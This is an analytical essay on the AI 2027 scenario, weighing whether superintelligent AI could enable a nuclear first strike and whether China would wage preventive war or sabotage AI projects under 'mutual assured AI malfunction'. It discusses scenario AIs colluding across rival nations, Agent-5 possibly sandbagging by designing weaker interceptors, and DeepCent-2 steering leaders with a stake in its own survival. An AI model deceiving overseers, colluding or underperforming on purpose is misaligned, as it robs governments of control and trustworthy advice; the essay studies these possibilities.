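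Early-warning radars may be the best targets for a small drone, since they are large, fixed and fragile. Ukrainian drones damaged one at Armavir, in southern Russia, in May 2024. But a country would notice the loss of its radars at once, and during a crisis it might conclude that missiles are on the way.

### Finding the mobile launchers

Agent-5's intelligence analysis would mainly threaten China's mobile launchers, which survive because an attacker doesn't know where they are. The attacker has to spot a launcher, tell it apart from ordinary trucks and decoys, track it, and hit it before it moves.

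In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft controlled the sky over open desert, but the official survey of the air war found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed a single Iraqi mobile missile launcher. They carried out roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's missile forces and facilities, while Iraq fired nearly 90 Scud missiles. Pilots on patrol saw Scud launches 42 times but found the target well enough to attack it only eight times.

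Sensors have improved greatly since then. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes a satellite collects along its path into a detailed image, and it works at night and through cloud. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large constellation of radar satellites built to look for submarine wakes could also find mobile launchers. The forum essay *AI and ISR* reports a similar view among researchers, that a moderately sized constellation could plausibly watch most of the areas where launchers are likely to be almost continuously. The essay's early evidence comes from North Korea, which is about an eightieth the size of China.

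A gap in the coverage costs the attacker a lot. Suppose the United States sees a launcher, fires a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive, and then loses sight of the launcher. At 60 kilometers per hour, it could be anywhere within 30 kilometers. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometers, covering the whole circle takes at least

(30 / 3)² = 100 warheads.

Covering all 132 launchers would take 13,200 warheads, nearly ten times what the United States deploys on ballistic missiles. A faster weapon would reduce that number. According to Pimpale, a submarine-launched missile on a low, flat path could travel 2,000 kilometers in 10 minutes. A launcher could get only 10 kilometers away in that time, and about 11 warheads would cover the area it could reach. Covering all the launchers would then take roughly 1,500 warheads, still slightly more than the 1,370 or so the United States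 deploys on ballistic missiles, which would leave none for the silos. Parts of western China are also more than 2,000 kilometers from the sea, so missiles would take longer to reach any launchers there.

Launchers mostly keep to roads, so the true numbers may be lower, though mountains would shield some launchers from the blast. If satellites or drones could track every launcher continuously and send new coordinates to missiles in flight, one or two warheads per launcher might be enough. Continuous tracking would help the attacker far more than a larger arsenal would.

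Tracking mobile launchers is also the hardest part. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, told 80,000 Hours that crews can hide launchers under netting and bridges and in tunnels. Radar satellites can't see into a tunnel. If a launcher enters a tunnel with five exits and a similar-looking vehicle comes out of each, the tracker has to follow five vehicles instead of one. China could also jam the satellites or shoot them down. This would interrupt the tracking, though it would also reveal to the attacker that China knew about it.

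Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As James Fearon summarizes it in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, combining the data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable, even with quantum computers, and a defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys. This argument isn't conclusive, because results about intractability usually concern the worst case or a perfect answer, and computers often find good answers to problems that are intractable in general. But the defender can choose how hard to make the problem, and an attacker who needs to find every launcher needs more than a good approximate answer.

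If tracking and striking together work 99 percent of the time for each launcher, independently, the chance of destroying all 132 is 0.99¹³², or about 27 percent. On average, one or two launchers would survive, each with one or two warheads. An attacker with good interceptors might accept the risk from such a tiny force.

### Leaving an opponent blind

Silos are easy to find. The attacker's difficulty has been hitting them precisely enough, and doing so before they are empty.

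Missiles are becoming more accurate. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that modern missiles are far more precise than those of the Cold War. Pimpale, building on their work, expects the average error to shrink to a few meters. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, so a missile that lands twice as close needs an eighth of the yield. If the error fell from 100 meters to 10, a 0.3-kiloton warhead could put the same blast pressure on the target as a 300-kiloton one. Pimpale thinks an attack with smaller warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make a leader less reluctant to order it.

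A small, precise warhead is useless against a silo whose missile has already launched. An attacker facing a country that launches on warning would therefore want to deprive it of warning, the ability to send orders, or both. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, separates the decision to use nuclear weapons from the systems that carry it out. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he explains that nuclear command, control and communications are the means by which a president exercises authority and directs nuclear operations.

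Fearon thinks countries can protect these systems fairly well. They can air-gap them, which means keeping them physically separate from outside networks. They can protect messages they must send by radio with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. He also points out that a cyberattack disables communications only temporarily, so the attacker still has to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers repair the damage.

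An air gap doesn't guarantee protection from cyberattack. The Stuxnet worm, which came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that wasn't connected to the internet. But its makers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment and reportedly tested the worm on copies of it. They could also wait months for results and didn't need every centrifuge to fail in the same half hour.

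The scenario's account of superhuman hacking is more modest than the phrase "blind and defenseless" suggests. In the slowdown ending, hundreds of thousands of AIs attacking China's main datacenter zone slow its progress by only 40 percent, and part of that slowdown comes from the effort China puts into defense. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the most promising routes for an attack are the supply of new chips, the power supply and the few people who work there. They also cite a theory paper that they read as predicting that better AI will eventually favor cyberdefense. A nuclear command network should offer fewer openings than a growing datacenter because its equipment changes far less often, but it may contain older equipment that nobody has examined as thoroughly as a superintelligence could.

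Cutting communications also doesn't guarantee that nuclear forces will be left without orders. British prime ministers handwrite letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders after the loss of its leaders. China's peacetime arrangements are more vulnerable. If most warheads are in storage and the missile units can't reach the Central Military Commission, the units may lack both armed missiles and the authority to launch them. A country that fears being cut off can put warheads on its missiles and let local commanders fire them, but this greatly raises the risk of accidental or unauthorized launch.

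Pimpale is generally confident about AI's potential for a first strike, but he thinks AI is unlikely to hack a warning system outright. He expects AI to confuse or delay the system, or to make officers trust it less. This may be enough to destroy silos before their missiles launch, if the attacking missiles arrive in 10 minutes. If detection takes two minutes and firing takes four, a President or General Secretary has four minutes to decide, and a well-timed fault in the data could use up that time.

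Hackers would create doubts for the attacker as well. If both sides have penetrated each other's networks, neither can be sure that a complex operation of its own will work, and Fearon suggests this could be a mild force for peace. He worries more that one side could clean its own systems while disabling the other's.

### The arithmetic of interceptors

Interceptors reduce the damage from missiles after launch rather than destroying nuclear forces beforehand, so they threaten silo, mobile and submarine missiles alike.

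Suppose 600 warheads meet three layers of defense, one shortly after launch, one in space and one near the target. If each layer stops 90 percent of what reaches it, and the layers fail independently, the average number that get through is

600 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.6.

If each of the three layers stops 80 percent of the warheads that reach it, an average of 600 × 0.2³ = 4.8 get through, eight times as many as at 90 percent. The same defenses would let far fewer through if a first strike had already destroyed 95 percent of the warheads.

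| Warheads launched | Each layer stops | Average that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 600 | 80% | 4.8 | under 1% |
| 30 | 90% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 30 | 80% | 0.24 | 79% |

The reduced force is also easier to stop because its warheads might arrive a few at a time instead of in one coordinated wave, so the defenders could fire several interceptors at each. Missile defenses that would be hopeless against 600 warheads could therefore be the last component of a workable first strike.

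As with the undersea drones, the failures may be linked, for example if all three layers rely on the same wrong assumption about what a Chinese decoy looks like. If there is a 5 percent chance that all three layers fail together, the average number getting through rises from 0.6 to about 30, almost entirely because all 600 would arrive in those cases. Improving each layer from 90 to 99 percent would hardly change that average, so a defender would have to make the layers less alike.

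Space has no air to slow a light balloon, so a balloon decoy can travel alongside a heavy warhead and look just like it from a distance. If each of 30 warheads brings ten convincing decoys, the defense faces 330 objects, and firing two interceptors at each would take 660. The atmosphere slows the balloons and exposes them, but by then the warhead is about a minute from its target, and an interceptor fired that late can protect only a small area.

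Current defenses fall far short of even the weaker rows of the table. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, in Alaska and California, and they have hit their targets in a little over half of about 20 tests since 1999. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting, firing four at a target gives about a 96 percent chance of at least one hit. At four per target, the interceptors would run out after 11 targets, including any decoys.

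Golden Dome, which Trump announced in 2025, is meant to go much further and includes interceptors in orbit. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that year that orbiting interceptors able to stop just one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of them, in a system similar to Brilliant Pebbles, a plan from the 1980s that the United States abandoned partly because of its cost.

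Orbiting interceptors are expensive because only a small fraction of them are within reach of a launch at any moment. They work best if they hit a missile while its engines are burning, which lasts about three minutes, before it releases warheads and decoys. If detecting the launch and deciding to fire takes one minute, an interceptor that flies at 4 kilometers per second can cover 480 kilometers in the remaining two. A circle of that radius covers about a seven-hundredth of the Earth's surface, and interceptors in low orbit can't hover over China. If their orbits are spread evenly, the United States needs about 700 in orbit for each one within reach. Stopping 30 missiles launched together from one region would take 21,000 interceptors, and stopping 300 would take 210,000. Orbits that pass over China more often could reduce these numbers, but the defender would still need ten times as many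 interceptors to stop ten times as many missiles.

### Who pays more

Strategists call the comparison between these costs the cost-exchange ratio. In an example from Pimpale, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can bankrupt the defender by building more missiles. If AI brought the interceptor's price down to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would win the arms race.

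Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. He supports this with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and producing and launching the rockets 31 to 51 percent.

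Those figures alone don't support a tenfold cost reduction. If AI made all research and administration free, the companies' costs would fall only by a factor of two or three, because they would still have to pay for production. To reach a tenth of the original cost, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale gives reasons to think some of this is possible. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But both firms are young and build few rockets, so they spend unusually heavily on research. A program that built 20,000 identical interceptors would spread its design costs across all of them, so AI would save less on each one.

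In the race ending, robot factories would provide the savings that missile defense still lacks, but they would also cut China's costs. If missiles and interceptors both become ten times cheaper, the cost ratio stays at ten to one in favor of the missile.

A country that can't keep up in missiles can deliver its bombs in other ways. Fearon suggests missiles that change course at random, drones released from merchant ships near ports, and small nuclear devices hidden inside the enemy's country in advance. He notes that drug smugglers already get large cargoes past great efforts to stop them, and a bomb could travel with the drugs. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defense. These weapons would restore deterrence, but some of them would create new dangers. A device hidden in a city is hard to guard and easy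 to mistake for terrorism, and its discovery could start a war.

### How much the robot factories could speed up

In AI 2027, faster thinking speeds up only some kinds of work. The AIs design the new robots of February 2028 at superhuman speed, but companies still have to buy equipment, assemble it and ship the results. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of American car factories would yield about 100,000 robots a month. The AIs also need some real-world experiments, though far fewer than human engineers would, because they have excellent simulations.

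Missile production would be slower to scale up than robot production. Solid rocket fuel takes days to cure, and a plant that makes it has to be kept away from other buildings because it might explode. Sensitive infrared detectors and radiation-resistant chips come from a few specialized factories. A superintelligence could redesign the missile around parts that are easier to make, or build more of those factories, but either would take up some of the one year available for the buildup.

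Getting the interceptors into orbit looks feasible. If each weighed 500 kilograms, all 21,000 would weigh 10,500 tons. At 17 tons per flight, SpaceX's Falcon 9 would need about 620 flights, nearly four times as many as it made in 2025. Larger rockets would need far fewer. An industrial economy producing a million robots a month could presumably launch them all in a year, but China could watch every launch and count the satellites.

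Testing individual weapons wouldn't take long either. By the same calculation as for the submarine patrols, 29 successes in a row would make engineers 95 percent confident that an interceptor works at least 90 percent of the time. A program with plenty of missiles could fly all 29 tests in a week. The tests would show that the interceptor can hit targets its own side built, but not that it can recognize a decoy that Chinese engineers, or DeepCent-2, have kept secret.

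Simulation has the same limitation. Pruet and colleagues quote a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI might let researchers make better predictions from incorrect theories, and so keep those theories for longer. A simulated first strike could match everything the United States knows about Chinese forces and still be wrong about a tunnel, a spare radio or a colonel's standing orders.

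Fearon's point about rehearsal applies even more strongly to a strike on the whole arsenal, which needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right. If 1,000 steps all had to succeed and each was 99.99 percent reliable, the plan would still fail about one time in ten. He overstates the difficulty slightly, because a planner can send two warheads where one might fail, so that no single step is essential. But spare warheads protect only against independent accidents, not against a mistaken belief about where the targets are.

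In the real world, adoption also limits how quickly AI can change the military. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. The race ending largely removes this limit, because officers accept Agent-5's weapons and workers follow its instructions in every detail.

### Would a superintelligence get around all this?

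Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, considered the question in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs*, and discussed it further with 80,000 Hours that November. They identify three ways to remove a second strike: destroying the weapons, disabling the command network and intercepting the missiles. They doubt that AI will deliver any of them reliably, because an attacker would have to defeat many different systems at once, the other side could respond, and a leader would want certainty. In the interview, Lalwani suggests that a President who was told that an AI knew with 100 percent certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were would probably have some doubts.

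Pimpale disagrees mainly about the responses. He thinks the country with better AI could defeat new silos, launchers and submarines more cheaply than its rival could build them. In the longer version of his argument, he stresses that the attacker could do this without new physics, using known technologies that are too expensive or too slow to deploy at scale today.

His case is strongest when the methods work together. Destroying 95 percent of China's 600 warheads would not be enough to disarm it, and neither would three layers of interceptors that each stop 80 percent of the warheads that reach them. An attacker who did both would have a 79 percent chance of suffering no nuclear explosion. Looking at submarines, launchers and missile defense one at a time can therefore make deterrence seem safer than it is. But the attacker would still have about a one-in-five chance of losing at least one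 city, and that estimate leaves out any failure that affects several defenses at once.

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead would probably make a successful first strike possible, but not certain enough to justify choosing one. This seems about right for a lead of a few years in ordinary conditions. Whether it holds for Agent-5 depends on how large the lead becomes. Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff, in which AI improves too quickly for others to respond, "could really change the calculus".

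Agent-5 is the sort of case she has in mind. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that by mid-2028 it has done the equivalent of a century of thinking in six months. At that rate, DeepCent's three-month lag in November 2027 would correspond to about 50 years of thought. Even if manufacturing and testing limits meant that only a tenth of that lead reached the battlefield, the United States would be five years ahead. Pimpale thinks a country with a sufficient lead would need that long to develop a first strike.

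AI 2027 describes a balance instead. By 2029 both countries have better interceptors and missiles that are harder to intercept, and they negotiate as if each could still hurt the other. In the interceptor arithmetic, improvements on both sides could produce such a balance. If better interceptors raise each layer's interception rate from 80 to 90 percent, the number of warheads getting through falls from 4.8 to 0.6. If better missiles then double the share that slips past each layer, from 10 to 20 percent, the number returns to 4.8. But the balance would last only if Chinese missiles improved as fast as American interceptors, and DeepCent-2 starts 2028 well behind Agent-5.

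The physical limits may keep the difference small, as Fearon would expect. But the AIs also design all of these weapons, and they have already agreed not to fight each other. Agent-5 has little reason to give American generals a working first strike against its partner's country, and it could withhold one just by designing interceptors slightly worse than it knows how to.

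## Why does China not attack before it falls too far behind?

A war could start if China's leaders expected American AI to bring down their government, through a disarming strike or in some other way, and thought they would do better fighting now than later. This could happen even if a disarming strike were impossible. In both endings of AI 2027, China's leaders come close to believing this. They ask for a pause in the race ending and also threaten war in the slowdown ending, but they never attack.

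### An offer the President refuses

In August 2027 the doves in Beijing suggest trying harder to steal American model weights, perhaps by sending people into a datacenter. The hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. China has also just lost its last spy at OpenBrain. It already knows about Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, but its leaders must now judge the American lead mostly from outside. After the whistleblower's leak in October, European governments hold summits to demand a pause, and China, India, Israel and Russia join them.

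In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind by November. The General Secretary understands that advanced enough AI could let the United States easily change China's regime. Chinese safety researchers have also persuaded him that the AIs may be misaligned, and he is scared. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans want their government to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he shouldn't stop while winning, and he agrees.

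AI 2027 doesn't list the concessions or describe how China's government, which has nuclear weapons and fears being overthrown, reacts in the weeks after its best offer is refused. China's leaders next appear in 2028, when their AIs are persuading them to arm against an American attack.

### The President's bet

The slowdown ending describes the danger more explicitly. When China considers war in December 2027, its AI is still as good as America's, but China fears that OpenBrain's extra compute will produce a lead it could never close. It was already preparing to invade Taiwan.

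The two countries are sabotaging each other's AI projects. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25 percent, partly because DeepCent has to test its datasets repeatedly for poisoning. Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain less. By February 2028 the American attacks are slowing China by 40 percent. If DeepCent-1's research multiplier of 150 does not already account for the sabotage, China's real multiplier is 90, less than half of America's 200.

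Before the President chooses to race, Safer-3 warns him that China might notice an American attempt to win outright and go to war to prevent it, possibly with nuclear weapons. China is already making vague threats to do so. Safer-3 says a compromise would give each country most of what it wants and leave more time to make the AIs safe. The President reasons that China might not fight, and that if it does, "a deal can probably be made before it goes nuclear."

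Whether this is a reasonable bet depends on how bad he thinks a nuclear war would be. Suppose he sees a 30 percent chance of war and a 20 percent chance that a war would turn nuclear, which makes the chance of nuclear war 6 percent. Let outright victory be worth 1 to him and the compromise 0.8. If he counts nuclear war as 0 and ignores the cost of a conventional war, racing is worth 0.94 and beats the compromise. If he counts nuclear war as −4, racing is worth

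0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × (−4) = 0.70,

and he should take the compromise. Since the compromise already offers most of what he wants, he is risking a nuclear war for the remaining fifth.

Russia might also fight. It is far behind in AI and hints at "strategic countermeasures" in the same month. The danger lasts until the two AIs make their deal in July. By August, AI 2027 describes war as "averted for now, and perhaps forever, if everyone sticks to the plan."

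### Why a promise of restraint doesn't help

A preventive war is one that a declining country starts because it expects to be weaker later. The standard explanation for such wars comes from James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon starts from the fact that wars destroy things both sides would rather keep, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

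Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 100. The stronger one would win a war 60 percent of the time, and each would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. The stronger country can expect 50 from a war and the weaker one 30, so any split that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

Now suppose everyone knows that the stronger country's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent next year. It could then expect 80 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, so the weaker country would get at most 20. The weaker country would do better to fight this year, when it could expect 30. Both countries would do better than fighting this year if the stronger one promised to take only 60 and kept its promise, but next year it would gain by breaking the promise, and nobody could enforce it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It can cause a war even if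 neither government is bluffing or has misjudged the other.

Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A rising country can try to compensate its rival for future losses by making concessions now. This fails when power shifts so far and so fast that the rival stands to lose more than the rising country could give it today. Power usually shifts between countries over decades, which leaves time for many small concessions, but in AI 2027 the shift takes months.

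Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise that would bind the United States after it had won, because the usual international pressure would no longer work. He suggests one possible exception, in which the United States trains its AI never to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a new AI without that rule. China would still need a way to check that the Americans had done this. A pause is easier to believe because it stops the shift in power and doesn't depend on how the United States would behave afterwards. This may be why the General Secretary offers so much for a pause.

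This theory makes the President's bet look worse. Some wars start because one side thinks the other is bluffing, and a few days of fighting can correct that mistake and make a deal possible. But if China attacked because it feared American power in 2029, fighting wouldn't make American promises about 2029 any more reliable. A wartime deal would need what the peacetime one lacked, either a real pause or a way to enforce it. The AIs invent a way to enforce a deal in July, five months after the President makes his bet.

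### When attacking beats waiting

Suppose the survival of its regime is worth 1 to China's leadership. A war now would preserve the regime with a probability of 0.4, and the damage would cost 0.2, so war is worth

0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

If the leaders wait, the regime survives with some probability *q*. Attacking is better if *q* is below 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they help in working out what the leaders would have to believe.

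Much depends on their nuclear deterrent. Assume that the regime is safe as long as the deterrent works, and has a 10 percent chance of surviving if American AI defeats it, because the Americans might leave it alone. If *d* is the chance that American AI defeats the deterrent, then

*q* = (1 − *d*) + 0.1*d* = 1 − 0.9*d*.

| Chance that American AI defeats the deterrent | Chance that the regime survives if China waits | Better choice |
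|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | wait |
| 80% | 28% | wait |
| 89% | 20% | about equal |
| 95% | 14.5% | attack |

For an attack to make sense, China's leaders would have to be about 89 percent sure that their deterrent was going to fail. Few governments are that sure about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and the obstacles to a disarming strike give China good reason to doubt that its deterrent would fail. This doubt probably best explains why China does not attack in either ending.

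The arsenal also affects the value of attacking. China's 0.4 chance of surviving a war presumably depends on the United States being afraid to respond with full force. Once American AI can disarm China, the United States no longer has that fear, and a war is worth much less to China. Leaders can therefore wait as long as they trust their deterrent, but if they think it will soon fail, they have to act while it still works, before they can be sure they are right.

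The 89 percent figure also depends on the assumption that China's only alternative to waiting is a very destructive war, valued at 0.2. If China had the option of a limited attack valued at 0.5, its leaders would need to be only about 56 percent sure before attacking.

### What China could do short of nuclear war

Cyberattacks on training runs take fewer resources than China's other options, and both countries already use them in the slowdown ending. But AIs do the hacking, so the country with better AI also gets better at sabotage. As China falls further behind, it needs sabotage more but is less able to carry it out.

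Delaney lists some cruder methods. China could secretly hire American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, damage a datacenter's connection to the power grid, or blow up the datacenter. It could assassinate leading AI researchers, though this would achieve less by late 2027, when AIs do most of the research. China could plausibly deny such attacks for a while, but if American investigators traced several to Beijing, the President would be under pressure to respond to the killing of Americans at home.

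Destroying datacenters with missiles would be faster, but the Chinese missiles that can reach the American mainland carry nuclear warheads. If China put ordinary explosives on one, American officers watching it on radar could not tell the difference. Nobody would mistake smuggled drones for a nuclear attack, and Ukraine has shown that they can work far inside an enemy's territory.

Even a successful attack would be very unlikely to put China ahead. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has 50 percent of the world's compute and China has 10 percent, so China would have to destroy 80 percent of OpenBrain's compute just to draw level. The United States would presumably retaliate against Tianwan, which holds about 60 percent of China's compute in August. Losing that compute would leave China with 4 percent of the world's total, so it would have to destroy 92 percent of OpenBrain's to draw level.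 An attack could still give both countries more time, which would help a General Secretary who fears misaligned AI.

An invasion or blockade of Taiwan is the option China has actually prepared. It would cut the supply of new chips but leave the United States with all the chips it already has. If the American stock of AI chips would otherwise double in a year and China stopped 80 percent of the new supply, the United States would have only about 13 percent fewer chips after three months than it would have had, and 40 percent fewer after a year. That would matter in a race lasting several years, but in the slowdown ending only about four months remain between December 2027 and Safer-4.

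A war over Taiwan could also turn nuclear without anyone planning it. China's DF-26 missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. If American aircraft attacked DF-26 launchers to protect American ships, they might destroy some of China's nuclear weapons, and Beijing might think a disarming strike had begun. Delaney adds that attacks on American datacenters would seem much less outlandish once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan.

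The most extreme option on Delaney's list is to explode a few nuclear weapons high above the United States. The explosions would kill hardly anyone directly, but the electromagnetic pulse could wreck the power grid and electronics across much of the country. Delaney thinks this could set American AI back by years, and that the United States probably couldn't intercept every missile. China would be gambling that an American President wouldn't treat the attack as nuclear war.

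### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Where AI 2027 mentions that China is considering war, a footnote cites *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper published the month before AI 2027. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence alone, and predicts that any such attempt would provoke sabotage. It calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

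Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction in name, but under MAIM a country disables its rival's AI project before it succeeds instead of waiting to retaliate. A government that expects this has less reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could produce a stalemate that delays superintelligence and leaves time to negotiate.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps that a worried government could take. It would begin by spying on the developers' messages and devices, then move to covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, spoiling a training run, or making chips fail more often. After that it could launch open cyberattacks on datacenters or their power plants, then attack them physically, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. If such attacks did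 happen, datacenters would be hard to protect, since burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally, and the total bill could reach several hundred billion dollars.

To keep the standoff stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments agree in advance on the steps of escalation, build datacenters far from cities, and let each other inspect AI projects. It also recommends that both sides leave their datacenters exposed to attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses to stay vulnerable to each other. In AI 2027, China does the opposite by putting most of its compute beside a nuclear power plant, where bombing it could spread radiation.

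Hendrycks and colleagues say that China "would not sit idle" while the United States built superintelligence in a national project, and they expect such a project to lead most often to extreme escalation. In the race ending of AI 2027, the United States builds superintelligence in a project closely tied to its government, but China does little to stop it.

Delaney breaks the argument into steps and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China expects that, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will attack well enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that the whole theory is right.

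His odds also imply a 42 percent chance that China mounts a damaging attack, so the restraint in AI 2027 is a little more likely than not. The chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 17 percent.

Not all of those cases would become nuclear wars, but it is a large risk to leave out of both endings.

### Would China notice in time?

A threat to attack a project works best if both sides know what would trigger the attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which has a clear trigger because a government knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack. There is no equally clear moment at which an AI project becomes intolerable.

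Hendrycks has proposed a red line for an attack, the point at which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI, doubts that another country could detect this in time. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), AI takes over research gradually, so each step looks too small to justify an attack. Even the developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it a good deal after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. Inspections would help, but a country would have to threaten sabotage to get them, and it couldn't make that threat precise without the information inspections would provide.

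OpenBrain's research speeds up gradually through 2027, reaching about 50 times its ordinary pace in September. No single month stands out to a government deciding whether and when to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work without an exact trigger. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without defining what would count as one, and no country has tested them by taking down the US power grid. A government can also show what it won't tolerate by starting with small attacks. They answer the objection that everything could happen within days or weeks by saying that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence.

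A vague threat can probably deter, but in the race ending China would have very little time to carry it out. Agent-4 arrives in September and Agent-5 in November. In those two months China's leaders would have to work out, without a spy in OpenBrain, what had happened, agree that attacking was worth the risk of war, and carry out a series of escalating attacks with pauses long enough for the US to reconsider.

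### Would sabotage stop anything?

MIRI also thinks that sabotage would usually delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch a training run closely, and if someone corrupts it they can go back to a saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. A government that expects to win control of the world's future may accept a delay.

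The sabotage in the slowdown ending fits this view. If attacks slow a project by 40 percent, it loses 0.4 months of progress every month and takes 15 months to fall six months behind. DeepCent loses only about two months between February and July.

MIRI found something similar in wargames, including the tabletop exercises based on AI 2027. The American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept building AI, but more slowly. MIRI had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though it warns that the sample is small. The games make the mutual sabotage in the slowdown ending look realistic. They are weaker evidence about war, because players don't have to live with the consequences of ordering a missile strike.

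Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow it down. If it kept going after several warnings, everyone would know what it intended. They concede that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

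Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues worry about escalation, because they consider threats to sabotage another country's AI coercive and think a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. They also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a country would lose about as much by stopping its project voluntarily as by having an enemy destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the attempt to dominate everyone else the real aggression, and sabotage a form of self-defense. They add that the race itself creates the danger of a mistaken attack, so better communication and inspections can only reduce that danger.

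This last point has some merit, since China considers war in AI 2027 without having agreed to any theory of deterrence. But the comparison with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program leaves out the main difficulty, which is that the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons and Iran could not.

### Why China might wait anyway

Chinese leaders may not believe in superintelligence. Delaney notes that doubt about whether today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. In the table, this doubt has the same effect as trust in the deterrent. If the leaders thought there was a 30 percent chance that superintelligence was a fantasy, *d* couldn't be higher than 70 percent and they would wait. This explanation doesn't fit the General Secretary of November 2027 very well, because he is already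 frightened.

He would also fear retaliation. The United States has about six times as many warheads as China, and nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Breaking that promise would be a huge step, and the promise makes China's threats in February 2028 less believable. According to Delaney, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. A President who remembered them might mistake a real threat for another bluff and keep racing.

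There is some historical reason to think China would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month. If the United States didn't start a preventive war when it had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, a much weaker government might well hold back too. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Johnson's advisers didn't expect a few Chinese bombs to end the American government, while China's leaders might fear that American AI would end theirs.

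China can also hope to catch up. It can steal models, as it did in February 2027. In the slowdown ending, it also sees the American lead disappear within weeks because of a safety problem at OpenBrain, and its leaders might reasonably expect another such problem. They have much less reason for hope in the race ending, where the gap is growing and China has no spies left in OpenBrain.

None of these reasons fully addresses the General Secretary's actual fear, which is regime change. A nuclear arsenal is good at deterring an invasion because everyone can see it happening and knows who is responsible. It is much less useful against an AI that turns officials against each other or helps protesters organize. China could threaten to launch its missiles unless the United States stopped its research, but it would have to persuade Washington that it would destroy itself over something that hadn't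 happened yet. If the danger comes from inside the country, the regime may fall even while its arsenal still deters invasion, which makes waiting riskier than the table suggests.

China's leaders also have little time to make this decision on their own. By mid-2028 they rely on DeepCent-2 in both endings, and it can achieve its goals by negotiating with the American AI. DeepCent-2 runs at Tianwan, which the Americans would probably bomb first, so it would have a stake in its answer if the General Secretary asked whether to attack.

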